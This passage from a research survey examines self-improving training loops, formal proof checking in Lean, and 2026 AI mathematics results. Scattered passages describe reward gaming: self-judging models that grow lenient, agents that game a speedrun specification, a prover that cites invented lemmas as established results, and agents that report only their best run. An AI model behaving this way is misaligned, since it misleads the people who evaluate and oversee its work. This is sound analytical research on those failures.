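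Running the programs in such a loop serves both to select tasks for training and to score the answers. Pu and colleagues separated these two uses. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. With the filter on, a program entered the training data only if it ran and printed the same thing twice, while with the filter off, any response in the right format could enter. The solver's reward depended either on the real output or on how many of its 16 attempts agreed. The proposer, which corresponds to the conjecturer, received a higher reward for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

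Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Difficulty measured against | Answers rewarded for | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Being right | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
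| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Being right | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Being right | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, a model that was never told whether its answers were right did nearly as well as one that was always told. With the filter off, the Python runs failed even when the models were rewarded for right answers, because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine, which left no stable right answer to learn. Such programs cannot exist in the artificial language, and there the models rewarded for right answers stayed close to where they started. The models rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages, because they could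 earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

Lean resembles the artificial language in this respect. It rejects malformed statements before they reach the prover and, time limits aside, gives the same result each time it checks a given proof. Lean therefore provides a formal loop with much of the filter as well as the checker.

Pu and colleagues also let through a fixed share of failing programs in a loop that used no real outputs for its rewards. With a 5% leak, test accuracy hardly changed (0.668 against 0.674), but on the training tasks the gap between how often answers agreed and how often they were correct grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even at 40%, the average over several kinds of task looked normal, so a collapse in the skill being trained can go unnoticed on a broad benchmark.

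Some of these results may not be robust. A 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, but when Pu and colleagues introduced the same leak after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481 instead of 0.686. They also report that without the filter, a proposer with access to the real outputs made an agreement-rewarded solver collapse faster, because the proposer's cleaner programs made agreement easier. In the artificial language, though, the proposer without access did more damage in the end. Even with the strict filter, learning eventually stopped, because fewer than 1% of new tasks qualified late in training and the model had used up the old ones.

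Code execution is also only as reliable as the tests it runs. *Veritas* (2026) compares tests written by models with the official tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model-written tests erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accepted wrong ones. Rejecting correct solutions is safer for a training loop, because it wastes good data but adds no bad data. Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model learning to predict physical motion earned an average reward of 0.373 on one type of task without giving an exact answer in 100 rounds. It had learned to make safe guesses that came close.

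### Loops that count votes

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside evaluator. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and another answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. A question enters the training data if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and the copy that writes the questions gets the highest reward when half of them do.

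This worked well at first. After three rounds, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6 to 49.9. Huang and colleagues measured only 46.4 for *Absolute Zero* with the same starting model, but its training tasks were programs, which puts it at a disadvantage on these benchmarks. Over a short run, a vote is not obviously worse than running code. But when Huang and colleagues continued training, performance declined for models of every size, after one round for the smallest and after three for the largest.

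Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same loop for ten rounds, after which the model scored 11.6 points lower than it had before training. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, check samples of the questions. In the first round 76.5% were valid, but by the fifth only 39.5% were. The rest lacked a condition, contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. Of the questions that passed the agreement filter, 28% were valid. The filter selects questions on which the model's answers disagree, and ill-posed questions also cause disagreement.

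To measure the damage from invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then again with those 507 repaired. The average score rose from 46.2 before training to 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones, so the invalid questions had cancelled out nearly all the benefit of the valid ones.

Votes also become less reliable as valid problems get harder. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a model attempted 29,434 problems eight times each. Where at least half of the attempts agreed, the majority answer was correct 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where at most six attempts agreed, this fell to 69%, and for more than a quarter of those problems no answer won half the votes. If a model trained on the majority answers to problems it was unsure of, nearly a third of its labels would therefore be wrong.

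Requiring more agreement among a model's attempts does not solve this. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compares majority votes with computed answers to questions about videos. With the smaller of two models, the majority was wrong on 57% of the questions, and on 21% all eight attempts gave the same wrong answer.

Errors can also spread between problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied why models trained on their own votes often end up giving the same answer to every problem. When there are many problems, each gets only a small share of the training, so the model is slow to settle on a separate answer for each one. All the problems together reinforce a general tendency towards a particular answer, and in a large enough set this tendency takes over before the separate answers settle. Voting rewards this systematic error more as it spreads. In a small model, removing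 the shared tendency prevented the collapse to a single answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

### Loops that rely on a judge

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, came closest to a direct comparison of evaluators. They trained three models on the same 7,500 competition problems without showing them the answers. In the Lean version, a separate program translates each problem and the model's majority answer into a formal statement and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks:

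| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Prompted judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Lean, and nothing if no proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with a fallback reward | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Known correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full Lean version matched training on the correct answers. But Lean alone did better than the judge on only one of the three models. The rest of the advantage came from the fallback used when there is no proof, which penalises the majority answer and spreads a reward over the less common ones. Chen, Fu and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever Lean found no proof. This did worse than a plain vote on all three models, presumably because it singled out the cases where the vote was most often wrong.

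Lean's advantage was small partly because the problems were first written in ordinary language. Of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. Chen, Fu and colleagues trace the Lean pipeline's errors to translation and other earlier steps, not to the proof checking. A sound checker therefore loses much of its advantage when a fallible model has to write the statement to be proved.

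The problems were also fixed and not especially hard for the models, which limited how much the judge's mistakes could grow. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes relying more heavily on a learned judge, to choose the best of many computer programs, and compares this with choosing by running them. When the programs were run, the choices kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 2,048, reaching a true score of 0.831. The judge's choices improved until there were about 500 candidates and then got worse, falling to a true score of 0.104, while the judge's own scores kept rising. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include one that fooled the judge.

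Limited outside checking helped a lot. In a ten-round version, the judge picked 32 of 512 programs in each round. When the system ran those 32 and retrained the judge on the results, the true score of the chosen programs roughly doubled, from 0.154 to 0.306. When the judge was not retrained, the score fell to 0.125.

The risk is greater when a model judges itself, because it can then raise its reward by becoming more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way drifted towards approving everything and, within 400 steps, lost about 19 points on an instruction-following test. Judges can also fail without any sign of trouble. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a judge meant to block training sets with too little variety. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave every set the same score, however unbalanced the set was.

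### Loops without any outside signal

*From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on their own unfiltered output lose the rare parts of the original human data, a result they called model collapse. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) tested larger language models, the OLMo-2 family. After several rounds of training on their own text, models of all sizes were no better at predicting text or at other tasks. The paper credits successful self-training to the people who design the filters and prompts.

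However, *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, a model can avoid collapse by discarding the outputs it is least confident in. This presumably helps only if confidence correlates with correctness, and avoiding collapse is a much weaker achievement than improving.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) studied self-criticism without training. Three language models revised their own answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Without outside information, the amount of text changed per revision fell by 55% between the early and later revisions, while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. A single outside check at the third revision brought the amount of change back up by 28%. This is weak evidence about self-improvement, because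 a model that already has a correct answer will also stop changing it, and new information in the prompt will produce new text. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, but the models were small ones from 2024.

### Reliable rewards and collapse

A reliable evaluator does not guarantee stability either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding it only for programs that passed an automatic grader. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The model can't simply have been exploiting a lenient grader, because its score from that grader fell too.

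Lin thinks training first sharpened skills the model already had, then narrowed it to a few patterns until it could no longer write working code. This was a single run, but scores also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. A training method that compares attempts at the same problem raised the final score after ten linked runs from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points from its peak within each run.

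Bailey and colleagues' Lean loop ran for 200 rounds without such a fall. Both loops had a dependable reward, so the difference probably comes from the training method, which kept the prover's attempts varied in the Lean loop.

An exact evaluator isn't enough to make a training loop recursive. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports on a model that wrote programs and trained on those that passed an exact evaluator, with no stronger model involved. The model improved from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. When both versions had enough attempts at each problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. Training had made rare successes common without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

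### Progress with imperfect evaluation

Learned judges of proofs have nevertheless become good enough to train on. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and a judge that looks for mistakes in them. A further step checks whether the reported mistakes are real. As the proofs became harder to judge, the system spent more computation judging each one and used the results to train the judge, without new human labels. The system did well in competition mathematics. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) also relies on a verifier that the model trains for itself.

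Judging a proof several times can greatly reduce errors if the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad proof in ten would accept only one in a thousand if it had to approve each proof three times. But if the judge misses the same subtle gap every time, the extra checks don't reduce errors.

A checker can also help train a judge that then works without it. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained judges on those labels. These judges beat ones trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. The human labels were for different material, so part of the gain may have come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. Still, some of the checker's reliability seems to carry over to proofs that nobody has formalised.

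Other loops have made progress on tasks with no single right answer. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model sets itself questions about documents and grades its own answers against a list of criteria, but the documents supply outside information. One model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts open-ended writing without outside data.

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) started from one simple mathematics problem and rewarded a model for setting itself problems that were unfamiliar but solvable. Without an external evaluator, models already trained to follow instructions gained 3.6 points on average, and reasoning models gained 3.1. *OpenSIR* also reports that the trained models stayed ahead of the originals with up to 256 attempts per problem, so training probably did more than make rare successes common. Runs from three different starting problems converged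 on largely the same kinds of problems, which supports the method's stability more than its open-endedness.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a majority vote can support a longer run. Before the loop started, they taught the model to recognise invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. They also used a fixed copy of the original model to reject repetitive questions. The loop still trained on majority answers, but after ten rounds the model scored 5.8 points above its starting level, compared with 11.6 points below without the filters. It had already gained 5.5 points within the first five rounds, so the filters prevented the decline but did not produce steady growth.

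People also learn from problems they set themselves, and mathematics advanced for centuries without proof assistants. Published proofs contain mistakes, yet the subject as a whole has remained sound. This suggests that a loop can tolerate some errors, but mathematicians have safeguards that a model voting with itself lacks. Other people read their proofs, a false lemma eventually contradicts another result, and the author can then withdraw it and the results that depend on it. There is no simple way to remove the effect of one wrong answer from a trained model. Developers can retrain it from an earlier version, but only after someone has found the error. Zhao and colleagues also make the comparison with human learning, and use it to argue for feedback from a real environment.

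### How much of the stability comes from the checker

The checker keeps formal loops from drifting into false proofs, and it is hard to see what could replace it on their hardest problems. When only one attempt in 19,000 succeeds, a judge as accurate as those in these experiments would accept far more wrong proofs than correct ones. The checker matters less on easier problems, where loops that relied on votes or judges have made real gains for a few rounds, and sometimes for ten.

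Part of the stability comes from excluding tasks that have no definite answer, which is less demanding than checking answers. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, filtering out such tasks improved stability more than rewarding right answers did. Li and colleagues' loop stopped declining once it filtered out invalid and repetitive questions, although it still trained on majority answers. Formal languages do much of this filtering automatically, so comparing a Lean loop with one in ordinary language overstates the checker's contribution. The checker also does little to preserve variety.

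None of these experiments weakens only the checker in a conjecture-proving loop. One could rerun the loop of Bailey and colleagues twice, once accepting 1% of failed proofs at random and once accepting every failed proof that contains a fixed, harmless-looking phrase. The arithmetic of drift suggests that the loop might tolerate the random errors on problems it returns to often, but would learn to use the phrase within a few rounds.

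## What the strongest mathematical systems show

The conjecture-proving loops described so far mostly trained models of about 7 billion parameters on school and undergraduate problems. In 2026 much stronger systems settled famous open questions, and in November one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In nearly every case, though, people posed the problems. If the systems had reached these results by setting their own problems, their record would be better evidence for self-improvement than any small experiment.

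### AlphaProof and its million human problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is among the best documented of the strong systems and the closest in design to a game-playing program. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search then tries the suggested tactics in Lean, much as AlphaZero's search tried moves.

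Hubert and colleagues used a specially trained version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, so that the prover would have enough different statements to practise on. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, only 60% of the translations were right at the first try, but the prover could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated ones. Translation errors supplied some problems that nobody had posed, although it is unclear how much the prover learned from them.

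During training, a scheduling program picked the statements and randomly assigned the prover to prove or disprove each one. It favoured statements that were new or that the prover solved only some of the time. The effect resembles Dong and Ma's pass-rate limits, but the program chose from a fixed stock of statements and did not write new ones.

The design did include a small feedback loop between the translator and the prover. The translator began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. It then retranslated problems whose correct formal version was known, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. When it succeeded, the new translation became training data for the translator. A better prover could therefore confirm more translations, which improved the translator and gave the prover better problems. However, the loop improved the problem supply only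 by translating human problems more accurately.

The translation work, which supplied the problems, took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). The main training, in which the system learned to solve them, took about 80,000.

### Practice on variants of a single problem

AlphaProof's second kind of training is much closer to self-play. When ordinary search fails to solve a problem, Gemini receives the problem statement and sample pairs from a collection of 791 problems and variants. It writes simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, while a separate program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and conclusion. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the prover then trains on the variants and the original problem together.

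The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training:

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiad problems | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

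Training on variants added about 15 points on the olympiad problems and 17 on PutnamBench, compared with the longest search. But it used 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computation as the search's 12 TPU-hours. For all 258 olympiad problems, that is 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run used.

Search also improves with computation. On the olympiad problems, extending search from 2 minutes to 12 hours added 10.5 points, or about 4 for each tenfold increase. Three more tenfold increases at that rate would bring search alone to about 56%, close to the 58.3% achieved with the variants. This estimate rests on only two measurements, and search may well level off before then. Still, without a search run that used as much computation, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the added computation.

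The design also limits how much such gains could build on each other. Gemini does not learn from the prover's results, so it is a frozen conjecturer like the one that fell behind in Bailey and colleagues' ablation. Each specialist starts from the same general prover and does not pass on what it learned. Solving one hard problem therefore does not make the next one easier, unless the two share a training run.

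The method worked well on some kinds of new problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry after two or three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

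Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts. Research also requires adding new concepts to that library, which they call theory building and leave to future work.

### Proof search on open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system applied to problems that nobody was known to have solved. Gemini writes proofs with gaps and revises them in response to Lean's error messages. In the full version, other copies of Gemini rank the unfinished proofs, the system develops the promising ones further, and AlphaProof can fill the gaps.

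They ran the full version on the 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that were available in Lean at the time. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the 344 failures. Two had been open for 56 years. Another, problem 125, concerns the sums made by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The system proved that, for any percentage above zero, there are arbitrarily large limits below which these sums make up less than that percentage of the whole numbers.

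A much simpler version also solved all nine. It only alternated between Gemini writing and Lean checking, without the ranking or AlphaProof. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the simple version only on problems that the full one had already solved, so it may fail on other problems or solve some that the full version missed.

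AlphaProof, a specialised prover trained on millions of formal problems, solved none of the nine on its own. The simple loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none. Success therefore depended on a strong general language model working with a checker.

The same team tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same conjectures to general models with a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. It was a few months newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison does not show that the simpler design is better. But on a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither a more elaborate agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers helped.

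Adamczewski also found that the models settled about ten percentage points more of the conjectures with each tenfold increase in spending, so further progress became steeply more expensive. There was no sign that earlier solutions made later ones cheaper, as one would expect, since the models were not training between problems.

Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. A single mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, posed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references. People posed the conjectures, but a machine can help choose which ones to attempt. Gemini picked these from a list of 2,649, with instructions to avoid famous problems and prefer good candidates for automated proof.

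A few results came closer to a complete loop. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about graphs that the automated conjecturing program Graffiti had generated in 1996. It also proved a variant of the graph reconstruction conjecture that researchers had formulated with help from another AI system, AlphaEvolve. In both cases, the conjecturing and proving systems were separate, and neither trained on the outcome.

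### The results of 2025 and 2026

General-purpose models had already reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language, which former medallists graded. The first Erdős problems that AI systems solved, in January 2026, were mostly easy and had attracted little work. One of them, Problem 397, turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test.

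Progress then became much faster. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that puts the October total at 377, most of them from a single prompt.

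On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's main library. Several checkers by different programmers also accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker could not have let a false proof through all of them.

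The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far from closed, although Schaul had imagined an agent pursuing one inside a closed system. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work out of an easier setting and into another that seemed to offer a way of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In Bailey and colleagues' loop, the conjecturer finds simpler related problems. Here an expert did at least part of that work, over months with the model. The October results needed much less guidance, but they too answered questions that were already open.

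These accounts describe how people used the models, not how the companies trained them. They do not establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic used conjecture-proving loops, or how much formal mathematics the models trained on. The autumn results are therefore not evidence that self-play succeeded or that it was unnecessary.

### What conjecturing systems have produced

Systems that do invent their own statements have so far produced more modest mathematics. LeanConjecturer, built by Onda and colleagues, uses OpenAI's o3 model to write slight variations on the theorems in a library file. It generated 12,289 statements from 40 files. Lean could read 10,950 of them, and 4,130 of those did not follow directly from a known theorem or an earlier conjecture.

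The team calls the 3,776 that also passed the aesop test non-trivial, but some of them may be false. The program had no trouble producing many statements. It generated 412 statements from a file with a single theorem, and it was still generating new ones from 25 of the 40 files when it reached its limit of 15 rounds.

Largely the same researchers then built the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*. Each proved theorem joins a library that the model reads before its next attempt. The model's parameters never change, so the loop improves only through what is in the model's context.

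The researchers started the library with three definitions from topology, the study of shape and continuity, with the names disguised so that the model could not recall known results. They wanted to see whether the loop would find a particular theorem from the research literature, which states that the overlap of two α-open sets is also α-open. Being α-open is a looser condition than being open.

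The loop makes up to 16 attempts at each conjecture, whereas the baseline writes a statement and its proof together. This changes which theorems turn up. If the model writes statement T with probability s(T) and proves it on any one attempt with probability r(T), the baseline finds T at a rate proportional to s(T)·r(T). For the loop, the rate is proportional to

s(T)·(1 − (1 − r(T))¹⁶).

Suppose the model is equally likely to write an easy statement that it proves in half its attempts and a hard one that it proves once in fifty attempts. The baseline finds the easy theorem 25 times as often as the hard one, but the loop finds it only about 3.6 times as often. Repeated attempts therefore shift the output towards harder theorems, though the loop finds fewer theorems overall.

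The experiment supported this. With the same budget, the loop produced fewer theorems than the baseline, averaging 106 per run against 328, but it found the target theorem in 5 of 20 runs, while the baseline never found it. The library also helped. When the model retried all 2,123 theorems from the loop's runs, it proved 99% of them with access to the earlier part of the library and 91% with only the definitions.

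This is a small case of earlier results making later ones easier, but it does not show that the benefit keeps growing as the library grows. People also had to recognise the rediscovery. They had chosen the three definitions and knew which theorem to look for, while the loop could not mark that theorem as more important than the hundred or so others in the same run.

### Two readings of the record

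The systems differ in how much of the problem-setting they did:

| System | Who posed the problems? | Who or what chose among them? | Did the problem-setting model learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, main training | People, with additions through mistranslation | A fixed scheduling rule | The translator did |
| AlphaProof, single problems | Gemini and a program, starting from a human problem | The same kind of rule | No |
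| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Mostly Erdős and his collaborators | Nobody: it tried all that were available | No such model |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | Contributors to the encyclopedia | Gemini | No |
| Claude, Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge | No such model |
| LeanConjecturer | o3, from library theorems | People chose the files | No |
| Conjecturing-Proving Loop | o3, from three human definitions | People chose the definitions and the target | Only through its growing library |

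The record gives considerable support to the optimistic view that checked search scales to the hardest problems in mathematics. In a little over two years, AI systems went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that formal methods work on more than exercises. The checker was essential to the last step, since no team of referees could have read 17 million lines.

A more sceptical reading is that the systems answered questions people had spent decades selecting. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) finds that the open problems in its survey of AI results overlap substantially with existing collections, especially the Erdős problems. These collections supply statements that are precise, unsolved and worth solving, which were the hardest for the loops in Lean to produce. Solving them does not show that a system could continue once they ran out.

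An optimist can reply that people gave these systems famous problems because they wanted the answers, not because the systems could not find problems of their own. A long proof also requires conjecturing many intermediate statements that help reach the goal. While working on problem 125, AlphaProof Nexus reached a lemma that AlphaProof could not prove, replaced it with smaller ones and proved them all.

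The failures suggest that this is also where the systems are weak. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined unsuccessful attempts and found that the system often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even after being told not to. In other attempts, it relied on invented lemmas that it described as established results.

The two readings are compatible because one is about solving problems and the other is about choosing them. The evidence about solving is now very strong, but there is much less about choosing, and most of it comes from systems whose goals people had set.

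### Whether theorems are the right thing to count

The mathematician David Bessis argues that the main product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems. On this view, a theorem matters because of the ideas people acquire in proving it, so the number of solved problems is a poor measure of how far mathematics has advanced.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the argument. As Williams notes, Terence Tao had explained in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The released proof may contain both, but nobody can tell yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

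One reply is that a correct proof is useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and a proof would establish those consequences. People can also study a formal proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even failed attempts helped their mathematician collaborators, who could concentrate on the remaining gaps because Lean had checked everything else. Understanding may come after the proof, as it often has with difficult human proofs.

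That reply successfully defends the theorem's value, but Bessis's point still matters for open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues require an open-ended system's products to be both new and learnable to an observer. If the observer is a mathematician, a system that produces true theorems nobody can understand would not qualify. If the observer is another AI system, someone still has to show that the theorems help it prove further theorems.

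### Why the record cannot isolate self-play

A strong result depends on factors such as the model's pretraining text, its later training, the computation used and human guidance. Measuring the effect of self-play requires changing self-play alone. The ablations of small loops did this, but the famous results have no such comparison. Even AlphaProof, which is documented in detail, lacks a search run that used as much computation as the training on variants.

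The record is also selective, because most failures go unreported. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled as open and reached 13 notable outcomes. Some were solutions already in the literature, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. The runs on 353 Erdős problems and 492 OEIS conjectures are more informative because their results cover every problem attempted.

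The speed of progress in 2026 also does not show that the improvement was recursive. Researchers were building larger models and better training methods throughout the year, and how much AI systems contributed to that work is a question about AI research rather than proof search. Faster progress would look much the same from outside whether or not the models' own conjectures drove it.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a strong model with equal computation, one only on human problems and the other partly on its own conjectures. Both would then attempt the same new list of open problems, again with equal computation and without expert guidance. Repeating this after each round of training would also show whether any lead the second copy had was growing.

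## Whether the lessons carry over to AI research

Self-improvement could become most fully recursive in AI research. A system that discovers a better training method can help build a stronger successor, whereas a prover that proves a theorem gains one more training example. But no program can certify that one training method is better than another, so researchers have to run experiments to find out, as would any system that took over their work.

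### What takes the checker's place

Measuring running time is the closest AI research comes to a proof checker. If a faster matrix multiplication routine must give the same output as a trusted one, a computer can compare their outputs and time both in seconds. The comparison covers only the inputs tested. Timings vary slightly, but they are quick to repeat.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any training on particular tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. The loss on a fixed text is a precise number, but each new measurement requires training a new model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent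 research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model, but less exact. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. When models already score near the maximum on such a benchmark, a higher score may only mean that a model has learned to reproduce the mistakes.

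| Evaluator | Error | Cost of one verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost none | Seconds or minutes | Whether the statement is worth proving |
| Running time | Small, and repeats reduce it | Seconds to hours | Wrong output on untested inputs |
| Pretraining loss | Small on a fixed text, but runs vary | A training run | Everything that later training adds |
| Benchmark score | Wrong labels, and runs vary | A training run and a test | Skills outside the benchmark, leaked answers |
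| Expert reviewers | Reviewers disagree | Days of skilled work | Faults that a fluent paper hides |

### What it takes to confirm a small gain

Suppose a new training method raises a benchmark score by 0.5 points on average. Suppose also that identical training runs, started from different random numbers, give scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. The number of runs that each method needs for a fair comparison is roughly

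n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² ≈ 63.

Detecting a gain of 0.5 points takes about 126 runs in total, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two methods are equally good (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (z = 0.84). Halving the gain to 0.25 points would quadruple the number of runs. Even with enough runs, the comparison can still give the wrong answer, whereas a single check establishes whether a formal proof is valid.

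Whether this is practical depends on how long each run takes. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts small-scale research, where one well-known system limits each experiment to five minutes, with its own work on a 30-billion-parameter model, where a run takes weeks. At five minutes each, 126 runs take ten and a half hours, but at one week each they would occupy a computing cluster for almost two and a half years.

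Small contests can therefore test results more strictly than work on large models can. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes one in which AI agents speed up the training of a small image classifier. Every solution gets 200 runs, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Even so, results depend on how strict the test is. The company Prime Intellect gave agents a similar contest, to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. The starting solution had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test.

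Developers of large models mostly look for gains big enough to stand out from the noise, or they test ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over. Random errors do less harm in AI research than in a proof loop. If only one idea in twenty works, more than a third of the accepted ideas will be false positives even at the error rates above, but most will be useless rather than harmful, unlike a false proof that exploits a bug.

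The noise is more dangerous when an agent exploits it. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best run, the method will look about 1.5 points better than it is, which is three times the gain in the example. The more runs the agent chooses from, the less reliable the reported result is, and readers can correct for this only if they know the number of runs.

### Agents that edit their own code

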